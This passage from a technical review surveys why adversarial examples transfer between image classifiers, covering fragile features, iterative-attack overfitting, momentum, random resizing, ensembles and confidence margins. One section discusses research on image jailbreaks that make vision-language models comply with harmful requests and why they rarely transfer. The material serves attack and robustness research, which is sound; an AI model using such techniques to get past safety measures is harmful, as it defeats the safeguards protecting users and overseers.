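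E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a faint texture has f = +1 in 90 percent of cat pictures and f = −1 in 90 percent of dog pictures, with labels y = +1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs. The average of y · f(x) is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the texture is useful. If an attacker can make f = −y in every picture without exceeding the budget, the average falls to −1, so the texture is not robust.

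Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a network learns any useful feature, whether or not it is robust or visible to people. Real datasets contain useful features that are not robust, and two networks trained on the same kind of data will probably learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses those features on the source model therefore also reverses them on the target model.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the second premise by training a network on images that look mislabelled. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A slightly altered dog might now be labelled "cat". When the new classes were random, a new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3 percent of the unaltered test images. In a stricter version, every image of one class received the same wrong label,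 so a network relying on the visible content would consistently learn the wrong answer. The new network still classified 43.7 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9 percent with random classes and 64.4 percent in the stricter version.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a partial alternative explanation, which is that the perturbations might also carry faint traces of the new class's robust features. Goh estimated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 percent accuracy in the version with random labels. They are less likely to explain the result in the stricter version, where the robust features in each image mostly point to the wrong answer.

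*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns should be called useful. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. This objection is about how broadly useful the patterns are, but transfer between two classifiers trained for the same task requires only that both use them.

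Ilyas and colleagues also directly tested the link to transfer by training five network architectures on the stricter mislabelled dataset, made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is the pattern the argument implies, though five architectures is a small sample.

In the XOR case, the product of the two centre pixels is a useful and fragile feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, but only the quadratic model could learn it. To exploit a fragile feature, an attacker also needs the source and target models to both use it, and the training data alone doesn't determine whether they do.

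### Perturbations that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a network can also have adversarial examples that don't depend on any shared feature. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack and ten more from different random starting parameters. He then searched for perturbations that pushed the attacked network towards a chosen wrong class while the other ten still gave the right answer. He tested the resulting adversarial examples on a newly trained network not used in the search.

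With an L∞ budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD examples fooled the attacked network 99.6 percent of the time and made the new network predict the same chosen class 52.1 percent of the time. Nakkiran's examples fooled the attacked network 98.6 percent of the time but transferred only 0.8 percent of the time. Under an L2 budget, PGD examples transferred 82.5 percent of the time and Nakkiran's transferred 1.7 percent of the time.

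He also repeated the mislabelling experiment. A network trained on ordinary L∞ PGD examples classified 23.7 percent of normal test images correctly, while one trained on his non-transferring examples classified 2.5 percent correctly. The second result is below chance because that network had learned the false labels. It gave 75.9 percent of normal images the label that the training set had assigned to their class.

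Such bugs can come from overfitting. Nakkiran made a dataset of nearly all-black and all-white images, with some noise in the pixels and in the labels. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart even if an attacker changed every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran also trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted even the wrong labels, and a perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was still robust after one pass through the training data.

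Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They said Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between features and transfer, because a new network trained on the examples that failed to transfer also learned nothing about the true classes. The two sides therefore largely agree about transfer. Nakkiran's result proves that non-transferring examples exist close to ordinary images, but he searched for them deliberately, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary attack produces them.

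*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction, using the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and separating them from examples that use fragile features of the data. An ordinary attack follows the source model's gradient regardless of whether it exploits a blind spot or a fragile feature. A later section discusses whether taking many steps leads the attack towards the bugs.

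### Smoother and adversarially trained source models

If bugs are specific to one set of weights, a good source model should have few of them. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that perturbations transfer better from simpler, smoother source models. Adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, also smooths a network. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) contains the largest recent comparison of adversarially trained and ordinary source models.

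They collected 36 image classifiers, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They tested transfer on a subset, with four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. The attack had an L∞ budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale and used 2,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

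| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Switching to adversarially trained sources reduced accuracy by 35 points on adversarially trained targets but by only 6 points on ordinary ones. Each of these drops compares attacks on the same targets. Comparing accuracy between the two kinds of target is harder, because adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The 36 adversarially trained models classified between 50 and 72 percent of those images correctly, so they would have made some of their errors without the attack.

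Adversarially trained sources are not always necessary, since ordinary sources also did well when the target was a larger model from the same family, such as DenseNet-201 when the source was DenseNet-121. The adversarial training was also mild, with a perturbation budget of 2 compared with 16 for the attack, so the figures are weak evidence of how sources with much stronger training would perform.

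Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same visible parts of an object. They support this with maps of how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. For a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on the texture of the feathers and patches of background. The maps illustrate this difference but don't establish that it causes the better transfer.

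The result is hard to explain with a simple reading of the features account. If transfer comes from fragile features, perturbations from a source trained to ignore them should transfer worse. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the fragile features in ordinary networks may respond to small, distinctive parts of robust features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A perturbation that attacks a robust feature would then disturb the fragile ones as well. This would explain why perturbations from adversarially trained sources also work on ordinary targets, though less well than on other adversarially trained models.

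There is some evidence that perturbations from adversarially trained source models resemble one another more than those from other sources. *PubDef* (2023) took 264 adversarial examples of the same image, made with different source models and attacks, and measured how many independent directions they spanned. For adversarially trained sources, a few directions accounted for much of the variation. However, the published plots cover only three images.

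Making a source model more robust probably does not always help its attacks transfer. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) recommended slightly robust sources for targeted attacks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied how strongly two image models favoured simple functions, and used each to attack the other. Attacks transferred best from the sources with the strongest preference for simplicity, but one intermediate setting broke the pattern. The paper interprets this exception as a sign that extra robustness in the source can hurt transfer. One possible reason is that a very robust source ignores fragile features that an ordinary target still uses.

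Gradient alignment is also harder to interpret for these models. Wang and colleagues note that most entries in a robust classifier's gradient are close to zero because many pixels have little effect on its output, yet the cosine is computed as if all pixels were active. They therefore compare models by which pixels an attacker can exploit rather than by the exact size of each gradient entry. The first-order formula still holds for small perturbations, but for large ones, an average cosine over whole images may be a poor measure of how two robust models compare.

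### Images and vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text, are hard to explain with any of these accounts. Many have similar training data and share components, yet image perturbations have transferred between them very poorly. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested jailbreak images, which make a model comply with harmful requests, on more than 40 open models of the time. Every image worked on the model or models they had optimised it for, but almost none worked on any other. Sharing an image encoder or a language model with the target made no difference, and neither did optimising the image for eight models at once.

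Adversarial images transferred only between nearly identical models. When models had identical starting parameters and overlapping training data, an image made for one raised the rate of harmful and helpful answers on the others from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with about 87.5 percent on the model it was made for. Further training weakened the effect, even on the same data. An image made for a model after one pass through its data produced a rate of only about 40 percent on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30 percent without an attack. Transfer became strong when the researchers optimised an image for eight models that all closely resembled the target.

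Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they mention another group that reported some. Their results are from 2024 and cover open models that are now old.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that attacks on a model's input can transfer between models, while attacks on its internal representations generally can't unless the models' representations are aligned. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes from an input on the way to its answer. They prove this for a simple case. One network computes a representation φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel in the product, so both networks give the same output for every input.

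A perturbation of the input therefore has exactly the same effect on both networks, but a perturbation δ of the representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best L2 attack on the first network, the change in the second network's output is the change in the first's multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/H, just like the alignment of random directions in the first-order account. For a representation with 4,096 numbers, its standard deviation is about 0.016, and the chance that its magnitude exceeds 0.1 is less than one in a hundred million.

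Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations of the images transferred well between these networks, while perturbations of the internal layers transferred little or not at all, with occasional partial success at the first layer. The L∞ budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, which is very large if the pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the test is weak evidence about imperceptible changes. Attacks on the internal representations of language models failed between independently developed models, whose representations had an average cosine similarity below 0.05, but often succeeded between 13 fine-tuned versions of one model, where the similarity was above 0.9.

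Gupta and colleagues apply this to vision-language models, arguing that an image acts more like a change to the representation than like an ordinary input. In the models they studied, a small network called an adapter translates the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Each model learns its own translation, and the translated images differed greatly between models. Perturbations applied after the adapter did transfer, which suggests that the adapter blocks transfer. Text jailbreaks also transferred between such models, though their success ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the target. The difficulty of jailbreaking therefore can't be the only reason that image jailbreaks failed to transfer.

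The explanation is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it for images. Because an image is also an input, the proof would imply perfect transfer between any two vision-language models that gave the same output for every image, however different their adapters were. Models that don't share image jailbreaks must therefore respond differently to perturbed images, even if they describe ordinary photographs in much the same way. Different adapters may well be the cause, but that is an empirical claim. Gupta and colleagues tested it only on models with a separate adapter, and they acknowledge that their similarity measures are not proven to predict transfer.

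## Why iterative attacks can fit the source model too closely

Iterative attacks are usually thought to transfer poorly because they overfit to the source model. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* compares making an adversarial example to training a model. The source model corresponds to the training data, and success on other models corresponds to accuracy on new data. On this view, a single FGSM step underfits because it treats the loss as linear, while I-FGSM overfits because it reaches a maximum that may exist only in the source model's loss.

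Fitting the source model too closely is probably part of why iterative attacks often fail to transfer, but some of the best-known evidence for this comes from experiments that changed both the number of steps and their size.

### The argument, and a case where it holds

The overfitting argument has four steps:

1. Taking more steps raises the source model's loss further.
2. Part of the extra loss comes from curvature that only the source has. (Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves.)
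3. The budget is fixed, so following this curvature leaves less of it for directions that also raise the target's loss.
4. The target's loss therefore ends up lower than after a single step.

All four hold in a small made-up case. Suppose a perturbation has three coordinates, the L2 budget is 1, and the two losses rise from zero as follows:

source loss = δ₁ + 2δ₂²

target loss = δ₁ + 2δ₃²

Both models' gradients are (1, 0, 0) at the starting point, so they align perfectly. An attack that uses the whole budget in one step reaches (1, 0, 0) and gives both models a loss of 1.

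Suppose an iterative attack starts from a tiny random offset, as PGD does. The source's gradient along the second coordinate is 4δ₂, so this coordinate grows faster as it gets larger. The third coordinate doesn't affect the source's loss and stays negligible. At the edge of the budget, δ₂² = 1 − δ₁², so the source's loss is δ₁ + 2(1 − δ₁²), which reaches its maximum of 2.125 at δ₁ = 0.25. The target's loss at that point is 0.25. If each model makes a mistake once its loss exceeds 0.5, the single step fools both models, but the iterative attack fools only the source.

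Most of the harm to transfer occurs after the perturbation reaches the edge of its budget. With an offset of 0.01 in the second coordinate and very small steps along the gradient, the perturbation first reaches that edge at about (0.92, 0.39, 0), where the target's loss is still 0.92. The loss falls to 0.25 only as further steps move the perturbation along the edge.

The case also depends on the norm. Under an L∞ budget of 1, each coordinate has its own limit, so the attack can push both δ₁ and δ₂ to 1. The source's loss is then 3 and the target's is still 1, so fitting the source doesn't lower the target's loss. In a real image, the directions that fool one network and those that fool several usually involve the same pixels, and they can still conflict when one brightens a pixel that the other darkens. But under the L∞ budgets that most transfer experiments use, the third step of the argument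 doesn't follow automatically.

### A case where more steps help

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the target's loss is δ₁ and the source's gradient at the start is (1, 2). The second component of this gradient is local noise, which vanishes once the perturbation has moved a distance of 0.1.

With an L2 budget of 1, a single step follows the misleading gradient to (0.45, 0.89), where the target's loss is 0.45. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient as it moves. After a distance of 0.1, only the first coordinate still matters, so the attack uses the rest of the budget on it. This raises the target's loss to nearly 1, more than twice what the single step achieves.

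Extra steps therefore hurt transfer if the source model's peculiarities grow along the attack's path, and help if they fade. It would take experiments to find out which is more common in real networks.

### Curvature and interactions

More steps almost certainly raise the source model's loss. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, FGSM fooled the four ordinary source networks on 55 to 73 percent of images, while ten steps of I-FGSM fooled them on at least 98.6 percent.

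Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, give a mathematical account of where the extra loss comes from. They approximate the loss near an input using its gradient and its Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. They then consider an attack that takes infinitely many tiny steps along the gradient, with no sign operation and no clipping. Let β be the step size times the number of steps. Each eigenvector of H is a direction with a single curvature λ. If γ is the part of the initial gradient that lies along this direction, the perturbation moves along it by

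single step: βγ

many steps: γ(e^(βλ) − 1) / λ

With β = 1, an attack that takes many steps puts about 6.4 times as much of the perturbation into a direction with a curvature of 3 as a one-step attack does, but about the same amount into a direction with almost no curvature. Many steps therefore favour the directions in which the source model's loss curves upwards most strongly.

The paper expresses this as a result about interactions between parts of a perturbation. Two regions of an image interact if changing both raises the loss by more than the sum of the increases from changing each alone. For example, if changing one region raises the loss by 0.2, changing the other raises it by 0.3, and changing both raises it by 0.9, the interaction is 0.4. The full definition averages this difference over the possible sets of other regions the attack has also changed. Under the approximation, the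 interactions in a perturbation δ add up to δᵀHδ. By the theorem, this total is at least as large for the multi-step attack as for the single-step attack, even if the two perturbations have the same L2 norm. In the first made-up case, the total is 0 after a single step and 3.75 after many.

However, the theorem is only about the source model. To connect interactions with transfer, Zhang, Wang and colleagues rely on an experiment in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), where iterative attacks transferred less well than FGSM. From this they hypothesized that perturbations with larger interactions transfer worse. They tested the hypothesis on 50 ImageNet images, transferring perturbations of equal L2 norm between ResNets and DenseNets, and found a strong negative correlation between interactions and transferability.

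They also suggest a reason: networks tend to agree on an image's correct class but not on the runner-up. If the source's second choice for a picture of a cat is "dog", an attack may work mainly by strengthening "dog", which helps little against a target whose second choice is "horse". A perturbation that weakens "cat" without favouring one alternative should transfer better, and under the paper's assumptions it also has smaller interactions.

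The correlation is evidence for the overfitting argument, but the theorem is weaker support than it may seem. It assumes that the curvature is constant and never negative, which excludes the second made-up case, where the gradient shrinks along the path. The theorem therefore describes what many steps do if the loss behaves as in the first case, but it can't establish that real losses behave that way.

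### Whether more steps really reduce transfer

The most direct evidence for the last step of the argument is the decline that *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* found as I-FGSM went from 1 to 10 steps. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) found a similar decline between 1 and 20 steps for examples made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4.

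*Curls & Whey* (Shi, Wang and Han, 2019) makes a weaker claim, that extra steps bring diminishing returns. If the steps get shorter as their number grows, the path settles into a smooth curve and one more step hardly changes it. Shi, Wang and Han were looking for the smallest perturbation that would still fool the target, so their argument is a reason to expect extra steps to stop helping, but not to make the attack worse.

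The decline may also occur because the iterative attack changes some pixels by much less than the limit ε allows. The algorithm in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* sets the step size to ε/T, where T is the number of steps. With ε = 16, a single step has size 16, while each of ten steps has size 1.6. Opposing steps cancel out, so a pixel that is brightened in seven steps and darkened in three ends up only 6.4 brighter. At that rate, the attack would need about 25 steps of size 1.6 to reach the limit.

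Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, varied the step size and the number of steps separately, using a ResNet-50 as the source. With a fixed step size, transfer improved as the number of steps rose, then levelled off. With a fixed number of steps, larger steps also improved transfer, especially when there were few of them. With enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM. They concluded that the poor transfer others had blamed on too many steps was due to too few.

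They also found that transfer rose with the L2 norm of the perturbation, but they point out that the norm can't be the whole explanation. FGSM already has the largest L2 norm that an L∞ budget allows, so if only the norm mattered, I-FGSM could never transfer better. Once the iterative attack has used most of its budget, its advantage must come from choosing a better direction, as in the second made-up case.

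Step size and step count therefore explain much of the conflict over untargeted attacks. Xie and colleagues used steps of size 1 and a budget of 15, and their rule for the number of steps gives only 18. A pixel needs at least 15 of those steps to use up the budget, which leaves very few to spare if its gradient changes sign. Such experiments therefore stop soon after the attack could first have used up its budget, and in the first made-up case the crowding out had hardly begun by then.

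The choice of source network may explain some of the rest. The experiments in which I-FGSM lost to FGSM relied heavily on Inception networks, while Zhang, Benz and colleagues worked mainly with a ResNet-50. Even with 20 steps of size 4, their I-FGSM examples fooled a DenseNet-121 on 75.4 percent of images but an Inception v3 on only 34.8 percent. Taking enough steps may therefore not make I-FGSM outperform FGSM for every pair of networks.

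### Targeted attacks need more steps, but also more than steps

Early targeted attacks hardly ever made another network output the chosen class. The early attacks that one team describes in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* ran for only ten steps.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that such attacks had stopped too early, since researchers typically allowed at most 20 steps. They ran targeted attacks for up to 300 steps on 1,000 ImageNet-like images, with ε = 16. The table shows the percentage of images made on a ResNet-50 that a DenseNet-121 assigned to the chosen class.

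| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| Logit | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |

The logit loss is the negative of the chosen class's logit, so minimising it pushes that logit up without limit. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the logit attack five times and got almost the same averages, 31.4, 64.0 and 71.8 percent. The step size made little difference, which is unsurprising when the attack takes 300 steps of size 2 and the total perturbation is capped at 16. According to *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024), targeted attacks need about 300 steps to converge and untargeted ones about 10.

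Stopping early can reverse a comparison between attacks. Zhao, Liu and Larson also tested a loss called Po+Trip, designed to keep the gradient from shrinking. When they used several source networks at once, Po+Trip succeeded more often than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8 versus 51.6 percent) but less often after 100 (84.4 versus 87.7 percent).

Every attack in the table also used momentum, random resizing of the image and smoothing of the gradient, so these results don't refute the overfitting argument. Without such aids, extra steps do very little for transfer. Zhang, Benz and colleagues ran plain I-FGSM for 200 steps with the cross-entropy loss. The ResNet-50 source output the chosen class for 92.4 percent of images, but the DenseNet-121 target did so for only 0.5 percent. Adding the same three aids raised the DenseNet's figure to 38.2 percent. Overfitting should produce this pattern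 of high success on the source and almost none on the target, and after 200 steps, the poor transfer can't be due to too few steps.

The choice of loss also affects transfer. Zhao, Liu and Larson attribute the advantage of the logit loss to the size of its gradient. If p is the probability that the source model gives to the chosen class, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that class's logit is p − 1, which shrinks to −0.01 when p reaches 0.99. The gradient of the logit loss stays at −1 whatever the value of p.

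This is unlikely to be the full explanation. I-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and momentum rescales every gradient before adding it, so a uniformly smaller gradient produces the same step until rounding errors dominate. The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions. The logit loss only pushes the chosen class up, while cross-entropy also pushes the other classes down. As p approaches 1, cross-entropy increasingly targets the few classes that still compete with the chosen one, and those competitors may be peculiar to the source model.

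A result in an earlier version of *On Success and Simplicity* fits this second explanation. With a ResNet-50 source, Carlini and Wagner's loss did about 20 percent worse on average than the logit loss. Like the logit loss, it has a gradient with respect to the logits that doesn't shrink (at least until the attack reaches its confidence margin), but it also pushes down the strongest competing logit.

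The choice of loss hardly matters for untargeted attacks. Zhang, Benz and colleagues compared three losses for I-FGSM, and examples made on the ResNet-50 fooled the DenseNet-121 on 75.4 to 76.5 percent of images, depending on the loss. Zhao, Liu and Larson also found that the loss affected targeted but not untargeted success when they tested 100 images on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial system. Switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss raised targeted success from 7 to 18 percent, while untargeted success was 51 percent with both.

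Attacks also succeed less often when the chosen class was unlikely to begin with. In Zhao, Liu and Larson's tests, the cross-entropy attack succeeded 89.9 percent of the time when the target was the second-ranked class for each original image, but 25.1 percent of the time when it was the lowest-ranked class. The logit attack succeeded 52.8 percent of the time with the lowest-ranked class. Kurakin and colleagues' iterative least-likely-class method thus combined a hard goal with only 20 steps, a loss that transfers poorly and none of the aids.

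### Momentum as a test

If iterative attacks overfit, methods that prevent overfitting in ordinary training should also improve transfer. Researchers have tried momentum, random changes to the input, and ensembles of source models, all of which can be used without changing the budget or the number of steps.

The next table gives average error rates (%) on ordinary networks that the attacker did not use as a source. Both papers used the same four architectures (three from the Inception family and a ResNet-152) and only images that all the networks had classified correctly. The averages are calculated from the published results for each network.

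| Attack | One source, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* | Three sources, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* | One source, Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.6 | 40.1 | 23.9 |
| I-FGSM | 24.2 | 57.8 | 15.6 |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 52.4 | 78.8 | 41.4 |
| I-FGSM with random resizing | – | – | 36.9 |
| I-FGSM with both | – | – | 65.3 |

Momentum changes the direction of each step. The attack keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of the total:

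gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇ₓJ(xₙ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)‖₁

xₙ₊₁ = clip( xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁) )

Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries, puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. The constant μ sets how much of the old total the attack keeps at each step. Transfer was best at about μ = 1, where the attack adds up all the gradients so far. This more than doubled the average error on other networks, from 24.2 to 52.4 percent, with ten steps in both cases.

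*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* explains the gain from momentum by saying that steadier steps carry the attack past poor local peaks specific to the source model. It also acknowledges that steadier steps give the perturbation a larger L2 norm, which may itself help. Without momentum, the pixel that seven steps brighten and three darken moves by only 6.4. If the running total stays positive, momentum brightens it at all ten steps, and it moves by the full 16. Reduced overfitting and fuller use of the perturbation budget therefore explain the gain about equally well.

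Still, a larger perturbation can't be the only reason, because momentum also beat FGSM by a wide margin, and FGSM's perturbations are at least as large. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that momentum reduces interactions, though again only for a simplified attack that omits the sign and clipping operations.

### Random changes to the input

Random resizing is a better test. At each step, with probability one half, Xie and colleagues enlarged the image from 299 pixels across to a random size below 330, padded it with zeros to 330, and computed the gradient on the result. They took the idea from data augmentation, the practice of training a network on randomly altered copies of its images so that it does not memorise them. Such steps do little to strengthen a perturbation that works only when every pixel lines up exactly with the source model's filters.

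Resizing alone raised the average error on other networks from 15.6 to 36.9 percent. A larger perturbation is a less likely explanation here than for momentum, because resizing has no obvious tendency to make successive steps point in similar directions. With resizing, examples made on Inception v3 by Carlini and Wagner's attack also fooled Inception v4 more often, on 16.8 percent of images instead of 5.7 percent.

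A test with six source networks gives the clearest sign of overfitting. Random resizing lowered the attack's success on the sources from 96.6 to 88.9 percent but raised its success on an Inception v3 outside the group from 43.7 to 69.9 percent. As the probability of resizing rose, the attack kept getting weaker on the sources and stronger on other networks. Regularisation has the same effect in ordinary training, where fitting the training data slightly less well can improve results on new data.

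Extra steps also stopped hurting transfer when Xie and colleagues added random resizing. With a fixed step size, they found that success on networks outside the group rose steadily as the number of steps increased from 15 to 31. However, the attack that combined resizing with momentum gained nothing from extra steps against adversarially trained targets.

Momentum and random resizing differ more in their effects on targeted attacks. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that resizing alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum alone made little difference to the poor original results. Momentum steadies the steps, but that evidently isn't enough if they lead towards the source model's own representation of the chosen class.

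### Ensembles of source models

An attacker with several source models can average their logits and attack the average. If each model has curvature that the others lack, averaging weakens that curvature but preserves the gradient the models share.

To see how this could work, suppose the first made-up case had K source models, each with a loss of δ₁ plus twice the square of a coordinate of its own. Their average loss is δ₁ plus 2/K times the sum of those squares. With an L2 budget of 1, this average is highest at δ₁ = K/4 for up to four models. The target's loss under the iterative attack is therefore 0.25 with one source, 0.5 with two, 0.75 with three and 1 with four. Under a single-step attack, it is 1 for any number of sources. If overfitting is the explanation, an ensemble should help iterative attacks more than it helps FGSM.

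The results match this prediction. Moving from one source network to three raised the average error on the remaining network by about 12 points for FGSM and about 34 for I-FGSM. I-FGSM went from slightly behind FGSM to well ahead of it while still taking ten steps of size 1.6, so small steps alone can't explain why it does worse than FGSM with a single source. However, an average of several gradients may also change sign less often from step to step, which would let the attack use more of its budget.

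The success rate also depends on how the attacker combines the models. With Inception v3 as the target, I-FGSM succeeded 72.1 percent of the time when the attacker averaged the logits, 62.7 percent when averaging the probabilities, and 63.1 percent when averaging the losses.

Ensembles didn't help equally against every target. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3 under an L∞ budget, I-FGSM with six source networks succeeded on only 18.6 percent of images and FGSM on 15.4 percent. Under an L2 budget, FGSM did better than I-FGSM, with 35.4 percent against 29.5 percent. Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised its success rate to 37.6 percent under the L∞ budget and 59.8 percent under the L2 budget.

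The three methods give strong evidence that iterative attacks overfit to the source model. They also suggest that overfitting depends less on the number of steps than on whether each step follows a gradient that other models are likely to share. When it does, more steps usually improve transfer.

### These methods in 2025 and 2026

Momentum attacks won both attack tracks of the 2017 competition. Xie and colleagues later added random resizing to the winning attack, which raised its average success against the three best defences from about 36 to 51 percent. Momentum and random changes to the input are now standard parts of transfer attacks, and most newer methods build on them.

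*Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats random changes to the input as a kind of ensemble. A source network that sees a stretched image behaves somewhat like a different network, so averaging gradients over many altered copies resembles averaging over many models. The paper's method stretches and shrinks parts of the image, then tilts the whole image as if it were seen from an angle. At each step, it averages the gradient over 21 such copies.

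With Inception v3 as the source and ε = 16, the method fooled three adversarially trained networks on 96.2, 93.3 and 89.7 percent of images. In 2018, momentum with random resizing had fooled the same three kinds of network on only 14.3, 14.0 and 7.0 percent, with one source and ε = 15. Part of the improvement comes from more computation. Ten steps with 21 copies each require 210 gradients, compared with ten for the ordinary momentum attack. When Liu, Ye and colleagues varied the number of copies between 10 and 101, more copies generally helped, although some methods gained little beyond a certain point.

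In the 2026 comparison, every competing method used the same number of copies, which makes the comparison fairer than many earlier ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) complained that researchers often added a new method to old ones without comparing it to similar methods, which made progress hard to judge. In the same 2026 comparison, a small source model, ResNet-18, often gave better transfer than the much deeper ResNet-101. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that perturbations from simpler source models transfer better.

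Among the recent targeted attacks that *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes, one avoids overfitting by altering the image as though it were part of a 3D object, and another suppresses other high-confidence classes as well as the original one. The second method seems at odds with the earlier finding that suppressing competing classes made the logit loss worse, so the effect may depend on which classes the attack suppresses and how strongly.

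The old convention about steps persists in untargeted work. All the attacks that Liu, Ye and colleagues compared used momentum and ran for ten steps of size ε/10, as the original momentum attack did in 2017. Their results don't show whether these attacks would transfer better if they ran for longer at a fixed step size.

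## How far past the decision boundary an adversarial example lies

An adversarial example can also fail to transfer because it only just fools the source model. Many attacks stop at the first success or look for the smallest change that works, so the input ends up barely past the source's decision boundary, the surface where the model's prediction changes. The target's boundary lies in a slightly different place, and the example may not cross it. An attacker can fix this by making the perturbation larger in the same direction, unlike overfitting, where the direction itself is wrong.

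### A one-dimensional picture

Suppose an attacker moves an image in a straight line away from the original. The source model misclassifies it beyond a distance of 1.0, and the target model misclassifies it beyond 1.2. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the source might end at 1.01, where the target is still correct. Continuing in the same direction to 1.5 would fool both. Transfer can also work one way only, because an attack made on the target would stop at about 1.21, which fools the source too.

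Tramèr and colleagues measured distances to decision boundaries on MNIST. They moved each test image in the direction of a gradient attack on the source network and recorded where the source and target networks' predictions changed. The source's boundary was 1.64 away on average (in L2 norm), and the gap between the two boundaries averaged 0.32, or 0.63 when the target was adversarially trained. A perturbation of length about 2, or 2.3 against the adversarially trained target, would therefore typically fool both networks, and the attack's budget allowed up to 5. The gaps were much larger when the source was a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier), which the researchers attributed to their implementation.

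About half of all minimum-distortion examples would transfer if the target's boundary were equally likely to be nearer or further than the source's, but the rates in the experiments below are mostly far lower. This is probably because the attack searches for the direction in which the source's boundary is unusually close, and another model's boundary is usually further away in that direction. The two causes of poor transfer therefore overlap, but a longer perturbation can make up for a direction that suits the source better than the target.

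The attacker can't see the target model's boundary but can require the source model to misclassify the example by a wide confidence margin. If the source's boundary is 1 unit from the original input and the wrong class's lead grows by 10 for each unit past it, a margin of 5 puts the example 1.5 units from the input. The original test of this margin, called κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack, used two MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly until κ reached 20, then levelled off near 100 percent. Against a target trained with defensive distillation, reaching that rate required a κ of 40.

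*TREND* (2020) reports the same pattern. Examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0, and from DeepFool, another minimum-distortion attack, transferred less readily than PGD examples. Raising κ improved transfer but required larger perturbations. The paper advises against using DeepFool for transfer, since adding a margin would defeat its purpose of finding the smallest change.

### Detectors of edited photographs

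The boundary's position matters a great deal in image forensics, where content detectors look for traces of editing. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) attacked detectors that recognised photographs shrunk to 80 percent of their size and detectors that recognised median filtering, which smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the median of the pixels around it.

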